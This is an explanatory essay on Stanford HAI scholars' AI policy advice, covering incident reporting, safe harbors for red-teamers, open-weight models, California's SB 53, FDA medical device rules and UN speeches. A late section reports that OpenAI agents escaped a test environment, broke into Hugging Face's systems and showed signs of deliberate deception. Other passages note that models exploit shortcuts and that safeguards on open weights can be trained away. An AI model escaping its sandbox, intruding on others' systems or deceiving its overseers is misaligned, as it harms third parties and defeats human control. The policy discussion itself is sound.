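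Adverse event reporting would cover both actual harm, such as a medical AI system's wrong diagnosis, and dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen. Officials could then combine reports about one system and spot a pattern that no single user would see. The proposal cited existing systems at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, and a 2023 recommendation from the National AI Advisory Committee, of which Ho was a member. Raw counts of reports would have to be interpreted carefully, because a popular model will generate more reports than an obscure one even if the popular model is safer.

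A safe harbor would protect people who test AI systems in good faith. Testing a model's safeguards often means trying to break them, which a company's terms of use may forbid. The proposed legal protection would stop companies from suing researchers for this work, and the technical protection would stop them from closing the researchers' accounts. The scholars wanted the government to require companies to provide both, and the Justice Department to promise not to prosecute such research. In 2022, the department had made a similar promise for good-faith computer security research, but much AI testing, such as looking for racial bias, is not clearly security research. Lawmakers would still have to define good faith so that attackers could not use the same protection.

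### The dispute over open models

The March 2025 response argued that broad limits on open models would hurt American developers without holding back China. Open weights let outsiders adapt a model, repeat experiments and look for flaws. The response noted that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were already releasing capable open models, and warned that American limits would leave more of the world dependent on Chinese models (Stanford HAI, 2025).

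Critics reply that a company cannot undo an open release. It can correct a closed model, block a dangerous user or shut the service down. Once people have copied the weights, they can remove the safeguards with a little further training and run the model where nobody can monitor it. If a future model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, researchers might find evidence of marginal risk only after the model had spread. Critics also doubt the argument about China, because Chinese developers can build on American open models too.

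The Stanford authors favoured targeted measures, including research on secure ways to share models, tests for responsible release and better tracking. They opposed rigid liability rules as impractical for open developers. Their argument works well for a model no more capable than those already available for download, since an American ban on it would remove very little risk. It works much less well for a model clearly more capable than every open one, because releasing it would add risks that weaker Chinese models do not already pose. Testing the most capable models before release would address this case without restricting the rest, and is compatible with most of what the authors wrote.

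### What three witnesses asked of Congress

Ho testified to the Senate homeland security committee on 16 May 2023, five months after his study of the Trump-era orders. He asked Congress to use AI to modernise federal programmes while protecting civil rights (Ho 2023, *Daniel E. Ho's Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security*).

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, has twice asked Congress to regulate both AI products and how hospitals and insurers use them. In February 2024 she told the Senate Finance Committee that health care organisations should be required to have a sound process for vetting AI tools, including ethical review. She also asked for public funding for a network of laboratories to help poorer hospitals evaluate them.

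By September 2025, Michelle Mello was presenting regulation as a way to get more AI into use. *Michelle M. Mello's Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee* (2025) argued that health care had plenty of new AI tools but was slow to adopt them, largely because people did not trust them. She wanted developers to disclose key facts about design and performance, and providers and insurers to prove that they had adequate oversight. She also asked the government to support independent research on how tools perform in practice and to change payment rules, because many tools save hospitals no money and proper monitoring is expensive. Finally, she asked Congress to update the FDA's legal powers, which she considered too weak in some areas and too burdensome in others.

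In October 2025, Russ Altman, a Stanford bioengineer and physician, addressed the use of AI in patient care and drug discovery (Altman 2025, *Russ Altman's Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee*). He recommended that health systems evaluate AI tools with experts from several fields, as Stanford's hospital system does. For drug research, he asked for public computing, training for scientists who could check AI predictions, and incentives for hospitals to share data with patients' identities removed. He also wanted the FDA to gain the expertise to assess drugs developed with AI, possibly through partnerships with universities.

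### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

Li attacked the country's most ambitious AI safety bill, California's SB 1047, in *Fortune* in August 2024, when the legislature was close to passing it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. They would have been liable if they failed to take reasonable care and serious harm followed.

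Li, writing for herself, called the bill well-meaning but harmful. She argued that developers could not foresee every misuse of their models and would release fewer of them openly for fear of liability or a forced shutdown. This, she said, would hurt academic researchers, who depend on open models. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had already said that the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, which addressed her concern about shutdowns but not about liability. Nancy Pelosi cited Li when she came out against the bill later that month.

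Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, which differed from Li's, was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could miss smaller but equally dangerous ones. He then asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a group of experts on the subject.

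The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The governor had requested it, its three leaders came from different institutions, and its authors did not write on behalf of their employers, so it was not an HAI publication. But many of the contributors worked at Stanford, and Bommasani was a lead writer. The report recommended public disclosure by developers, adverse event reporting and safe harbors for outside testers, all of which he and his colleagues had recommended to the federal government three months earlier. It also called for whistleblower protections, and it took no position on any particular bill.

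The following month, Wiener added transparency requirements to a new bill, SB 53, and credited the report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Members of the public can also report incidents, which the EU's AI Act does not provide for. SB 53 does not include a safe harbor or require outside audits.

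This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the federal record, because the sponsor named the report as a source. But the credit belongs to the whole group and not to HAI. Stanford's part continued in September 2026, when Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan advised the state's technology department on implementing the law's transparency requirements.

### Generative AI in medical devices

The FDA asked for advice on generative AI in August 2026. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), its discussion paper posed 26 questions and was neither draft nor final guidance. Some questions covered how to assess risk, how to test a device's competence before sale and how to monitor it afterwards. Others were about AI agents and "device master files" for foundation models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential technical information that other companies can rely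 on in their own applications, so a hospital software firm would not need to know everything about the model inside its product. The FDA (2026) set a deadline of 19 October for responses.

Fourteen of the sixteen Stanford scholars who replied that day belong to a committee on health care AI that Mello chairs, according to Stanford HAI's *Healthcare AI Policy*. The committee holds a closed workshop each year with officials, doctors, developers and patient advocates. The June 2026 workshop was about AI for therapy and emotional support.

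Three of the sixteen, Jared Moore, Nicole Martinez-Martin and Meinhardt, had already made detailed proposals on that subject to the FDA. In Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), they and three co-authors from other institutions asked for a trusted outside evaluator to test therapy chatbots, drawing on clinicians' expertise. Developers would have to give evaluators technical access to the same models the public uses, and report their test results and safety procedures. Companies would also have to state which products they designed for therapy. The six also wanted chatbots designed not to flatter users or encourage one-sided emotional attachment.

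Requiring companies to label therapy products would clarify which ones the FDA should examine. But a rule based only on a product's stated purpose would not cover general chatbots, which many people use for emotional support even though no company sells them as therapy.

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the 2026 paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency plans to develop a policy on these devices, Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

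## Speeches at the United Nations and the Paris summit, and the case for evidence-based policy

HAI's scholars have also urged governments to jointly fund AI research. In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States and its allies create a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI). In *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a white paper that HAI published in May 2022, Zhang, Lawrence and six Stanford colleagues set out how such an institute might run.

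### A research institute shared by allies

The white paper describes several obstacles to AI research across borders. Researchers may struggle to find suitable partners abroad. Foreign governments may not know whom to approach in Washington, where dozens of agencies carry out or fund research. Countries such as Germany and South Korea each have one lead agency. Even willing partners may have unequal access to computing, data and money, and their countries may have conflicting rules on sharing data or owning inventions. MAIRI's members would agree on default rules in a founding agreement, so they would not have to negotiate them again for each new project.

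The institute would have a laboratory at an American university for basic and applied research and for research on governing AI. It would also offer fellowships and host short visits and conferences. The laboratory would distinguish it from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that does no AI research of its own.

The paper compared three ways to set it up. A federally funded research and development center, a type of government-sponsored laboratory, would have stable money but would take a long time to create. An endowment shared with other governments could pay for research out of its interest, but costs can outgrow the fund. The endowment of the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation, for example, had not grown since 1984. The paper favored a cooperative agreement, under which the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the host university and stay closely involved.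 NSF had used such agreements for 18 national AI research institutes in 2020 and 2021, and most of them were already running. The paper reported little systematic evidence on which model produces the best research, so its preference rests mainly on speed and flexibility.

Membership would be open to "like-minded" governments that signed the founding agreement and contributed money, equipment, data or staff in proportion to their means. The United States would start with a few close partners, because a larger group would negotiate more slowly. The paper mentions nine countries with suitable existing ties, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, without formally recommending any of them. Members would set broad priorities, and an independent academic committee would choose the projects.

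To support international collaboration, the authors cited a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that researchers working across countries produced a higher share of heavily cited papers than those working within one country. This is weak evidence for a new institute, because strong researchers already attract foreign partners, and a paper with authors in four countries can draw citations from all four. The cost argument is better, because a group of countries can afford computing that few of them could buy alone. The authors' university would also have been an obvious candidate to host the laboratory.

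### Li at the Security Council

Li presented the idea to the UN Security Council on 19 December 2024, at a meeting on AI and international security. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who was presiding, had invited her. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*, Li (2024) said that she was giving her own views and did not speak for any organisation.

She began by arguing that a few large companies and countries dominated AI because training advanced systems takes so much computing and data. She asked governments for a "moonshot mentality", meaning ambitious public spending on basic research, education and shared resources, and she wanted a worldwide resource similar to the US pilot of the National AI Research Resource. She did not say how much this would cost or who would pay for it.

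Her second request was for MAIRI, though her version was less specific than the white paper's. Zhang and colleagues had planned a laboratory in the United States, run with allies, that would reinforce American leadership and counter authoritarian uses of AI. Li described "a network of research hubs" and named neither a host nor any members. That wording suited a council that includes China and Russia, but Li also wanted the institute to set norms "rooted in democratic values" and to leave no country behind. Those aims are hard to reconcile, because limiting membership to allied democracies would exclude many of the countries that most lack computing, and members would have trouble agreeing on those values if every country could join.

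Two and a half years after the white paper, Li was still presenting MAIRI as something she envisioned, so it did not yet exist. The plan had depended on Congress to authorise and fund it.

Finally, Li called for policy based on evidence. She named bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as known risks, but said much about their scale remained unclear, and she proposed a global research agenda to study it. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and for new restrictions by 2026, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), while Li proposed no rule on military AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said at the same meeting there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, and asked governments not to hinder open models.

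### The Paris summit

Two months later Li gave the opening keynote at the AI Action Summit in Paris, held on 10 and 11 February 2025. She called for human-centred AI governed by pragmatic, science-based policies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), a set of interviews with the institute's delegation.

In her interview, Li said that governments should start from "science, not science fiction", an idea she had also put forward in the *Financial Times*, and learn what AI can do before regulating it. She also wanted them to be pragmatic, setting guardrails that still protect innovation, and to support everyone involved in AI, including universities and the public sector as well as companies. These three ideas rule out very little, since a supporter and an opponent of California's SB 1047, the safety bill Li had opposed the year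 before, could both have claimed to be scientific and pragmatic.

Li found the summit "quite energizing" because so many heads of state were taking AI seriously. Rob Reich, a political scientist and HAI senior fellow, was much more critical, and thought the summit had turned from safety towards opportunity and national self-interest. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", and within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Reich said safety had become "an afterthought" at "a particularly troubling moment", when the heads of leading AI companies were warning that radically transformative systems were close. The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the final statement, even though Reich thought it was already watered down.

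Reich agreed with Li that worries about AI consciousness were science fiction, and he too wanted innovation, but he did not think this justified setting aside other dangers. He also rejected the claim that safety rules merely protect big companies from competition, pointing out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had caught up at a fraction of the cost. That reply is not convincing, because DeepSeek's success shows that a newcomer could compete under the rules of the time, but stricter rules could still make it harder for the next one.

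Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, expected lighter regulation in the United States and more openness to innovation in Europe. Both forecasts have held up so far. The White House plan of July 2025 put few duties on developers, and in November the European Commission proposed delaying some of its rules. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow, saw more interest in safety at the side events, where researchers discussed harms already happening. Some feared that governments would reduce their safety promises to symbolic ones.

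### The argument for evidence-based policy

Li's slogan leaves open what governments should do about a danger that science has not yet settled. Twenty scholars answered that question in the journal *Science* on 31 July 2025. Rishi Bommasani was the lead author, and his co-authors included Li, Yejin Choi, Daniel Ho and Percy Liang, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). All three leaders of the expert group that had advised California's governor also took part. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

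1. Scientific evidence should inform AI policy.
2. For some serious risks the evidence is only partial, and experts disagree.
3. If governments act too early, their rules may be useless. If they wait, people may come to harm.
4. Governments can make evidence arrive sooner.
5. Governments should therefore adopt measures now that will produce it.

The opening premise is hard to apply because fields differ on what counts as evidence. Health officials rely on randomised trials and observed outcomes, while economic officials also accept forecasts. A standard that admits only observed harm would exclude risks that have not yet caused harm. The scholars recommended judging AI by its marginal risk, as Stanford scholars had earlier proposed for open models, but they did not choose a single standard of evidence.

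Li and her co-authors drew their evidence from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report found that AI was already causing harm through scams, sexual images made without consent, unreliable answers, bias and breaches of privacy. The evidence was partial for large job losses, for help with hacking or biological attacks, and for loss of human control over AI. Their paper therefore treats loss of control, which critics often dismiss as science fiction, as an unsettled scientific question.

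The proposals follow from the claim that governments can speed up the gathering of evidence. Governments should give companies incentives to let outsiders test models before release, and testers should publish how much time and access they had and whether the company paid them. Large developers should have to disclose more about their safety practices to the public. Governments should also monitor harm after release and protect good-faith outside researchers, as some of the same scholars had already recommended to the White House. Where society is poorly defended even without AI, governments can strengthen its defences immediately, for example by monitoring the companies that sell biological materials as well as the AI models that might help someone design a weapon.

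In February 2025, three scholars who want stronger rules, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof can lead governments to neglect severe or new risks, and that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They cited an earlier version of the Stanford-led proposal and an article by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst".

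The *Science* paper, published five months later, acknowledged the same danger and described how tobacco companies had exploited inconclusive studies and fossil fuel companies had misled the public about climate change. It argued that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt rules that produce it. Casper and his co-authors had also wanted the first rules to help people identify and study risks, so the two papers recommend largely the same first steps.

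A hypothetical example shows why producing evidence can be better than acting without it or waiting. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and safeguards costing $500 million would prevent it. The expected harm is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the safeguards are worth buying even though the harm will probably never happen. But suppose a $50 million test could show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer could test first and pay for the safeguards only if the model failed, at an expected cost of $50 million plus 1% of $500 million, or $55 million.

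But the saving depends on how good the test is. If it misses half of the dangerous models, a 0.5% chance of $100 billion in harm remains, which adds an expected $500 million. The total is then about $553 million, and buying the safeguards without testing would be cheaper. The case for evidence first is therefore strong where tests are reliable and developers run them before release, but weaker for new dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Reports of harm after release help least with a rare disaster, because the first report may come only after the disaster has happened.

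The scholars did not say how much evidence should be enough for more burdensome rules, such as a duty to withhold a dangerous model. They hoped that a process for reaching scientific consensus would help governments decide, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the machine learning conference NeurIPS lead that process. A government could learn from a consensus how likely a harm is, but it would still have to choose how much risk to accept.

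### Choi's case for smaller models

Choi, a computer scientist and HAI senior fellow, addressed the Security Council on 24 September 2025, when South Korea, where she grew up, held the presidency. Like Li, she objected that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. In *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* (Choi, 2025), she traced this partly to the science, arguing that developers had put most of their money and effort into one method, training ever larger systems on ever more data.

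She asked for research into smaller models that learn from far less data, adapt through interaction and recognise what they do not know. She noted that children acquire common sense by observing the world, not by reading large amounts of text. Leading models did worse in many languages other than English and reflected narrow cultural assumptions, and she thought correcting them afterwards would not be enough, so she also wanted developers to design systems for many languages and cultures from the start.

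Choi asked governments and international bodies to fund risky research that companies neglect, build shared public infrastructure, and train people through fellowships, exchanges and joint institutes. The infrastructure would include open datasets in many languages, tests of how well models handle different cultures, and computing for universities and countries that lack it. MAIRI would fit her description of a joint institute, though she did not mention it by name.

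Smaller models would let more people do useful research, and a government could run one without depending on a foreign company. But they might not reduce the concentration of power that Choi described, because a company with a thousand times more computing power than a university can use the same efficient methods to train a better model. Her case for public datasets and tests doesn't depend on closing that gap. Companies have little commercial reason to collect data in a language with few paying customers, so public money could make a real difference there.

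### Safety and slowing down in September 2026

A year later the debate was more urgent. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development of the most advanced models and were about to address the Security Council themselves. At the UN on 22 September 2026, President Trump dismissed fears of an existential threat as a hoax. Li gave a Bloomberg Television interview the same day, which 凤凰网's *李飞飞谈AI安全* (2026) reported in Chinese.

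She argued that companies should not be the only judges of their own systems' safety. Their researchers can assess a particular model, she said, but government, industry and universities should set the wider standards together, with benchmarks from independent bodies. This proposal is more specific than her advice in Paris, and it matches the *Science* paper's call for outside testing. She did not join the call to slow down, and she said that any threat to human existence would depend on how people chose to build, govern and use AI.

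On the same date, HAI published *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, a discussion of that question with Reich, the physicist Surya Ganguli and the computer scientist Diyi Yang. They began with a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. Yang said researchers already knew that models exploit shortcuts to reach a goal, but it was new for hundreds of agents to work together over a long period. Ganguli said the science of such groups was only beginning.

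Reich was more worried by the signs of deliberate deception that outside researchers described in their reports on the incident. He saw "genuine cause for concern" because nobody could yet properly explain the behaviour of the most advanced models. The panelists thought competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made a slowdown difficult. Their suggestions included independent testing, more transparency, public oversight and far more money for research into how AI behaves.

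The 2025 article in *Science* listed loss of control among the risks with partial evidence. The documented incident, in which agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, makes that risk much harder to treat as fiction, though it does not prove that people could lose control permanently. Opinion within HAI still varied. Its director, James Landay, told the *San Francisco Examiner* that month that he wanted more transparency and less "doomerism", according to Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance*.

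### Li's business interests

Li co-founded World Labs in 2024. The company builds "world models", which generate and reconstruct three-dimensional environments and can help train robots. On 28 September 2026, six days after Li's Bloomberg interview, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that the chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. AMD paid in stock and completed the purchase on 16 November. Li became AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist and reports to the chief executive, Lisa Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

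These interests overlap with Li's policy advice. AMD competes with Nvidia to sell the processors that run AI, and governments that followed her advice on public computing would need to buy many of them. She first proposed this in 2019, well before she had a stake in World Labs or a post at AMD, so neither can explain why she holds the view, but both are relevant when she repeats it. In her 2024 speech to the Security Council, she described the promise of "spatial intelligence", the field World Labs works in. The biographical note on the published text lists her Stanford posts, a nonprofit and three national academies, but not World Labs.

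Her call for independent evaluation, by contrast, could bring more scrutiny to her own business. In the interview, she said the problem of judging whether a system works as intended also applied to world models.

Li has also spoken recently about the military uses of AI, which her Security Council speech barely mentioned. In 2018, as a chief scientist at Google Cloud, she said it was against her principles to work on any project she thought would weaponise AI. Internal emails from that year show her supporting Google's contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon while urging colleagues to keep any mention of AI out of the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, reported a change of position. Li said on the writer Walter Isaacson's podcast that it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to expect armies not to use AI, and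 that it was sometimes needed "to defend peace". The two statements are strictly compatible, since the first was about her own work and the second about what armies will do. But when Isaacson asked whether technology companies should work with the military, she declined to take a side.
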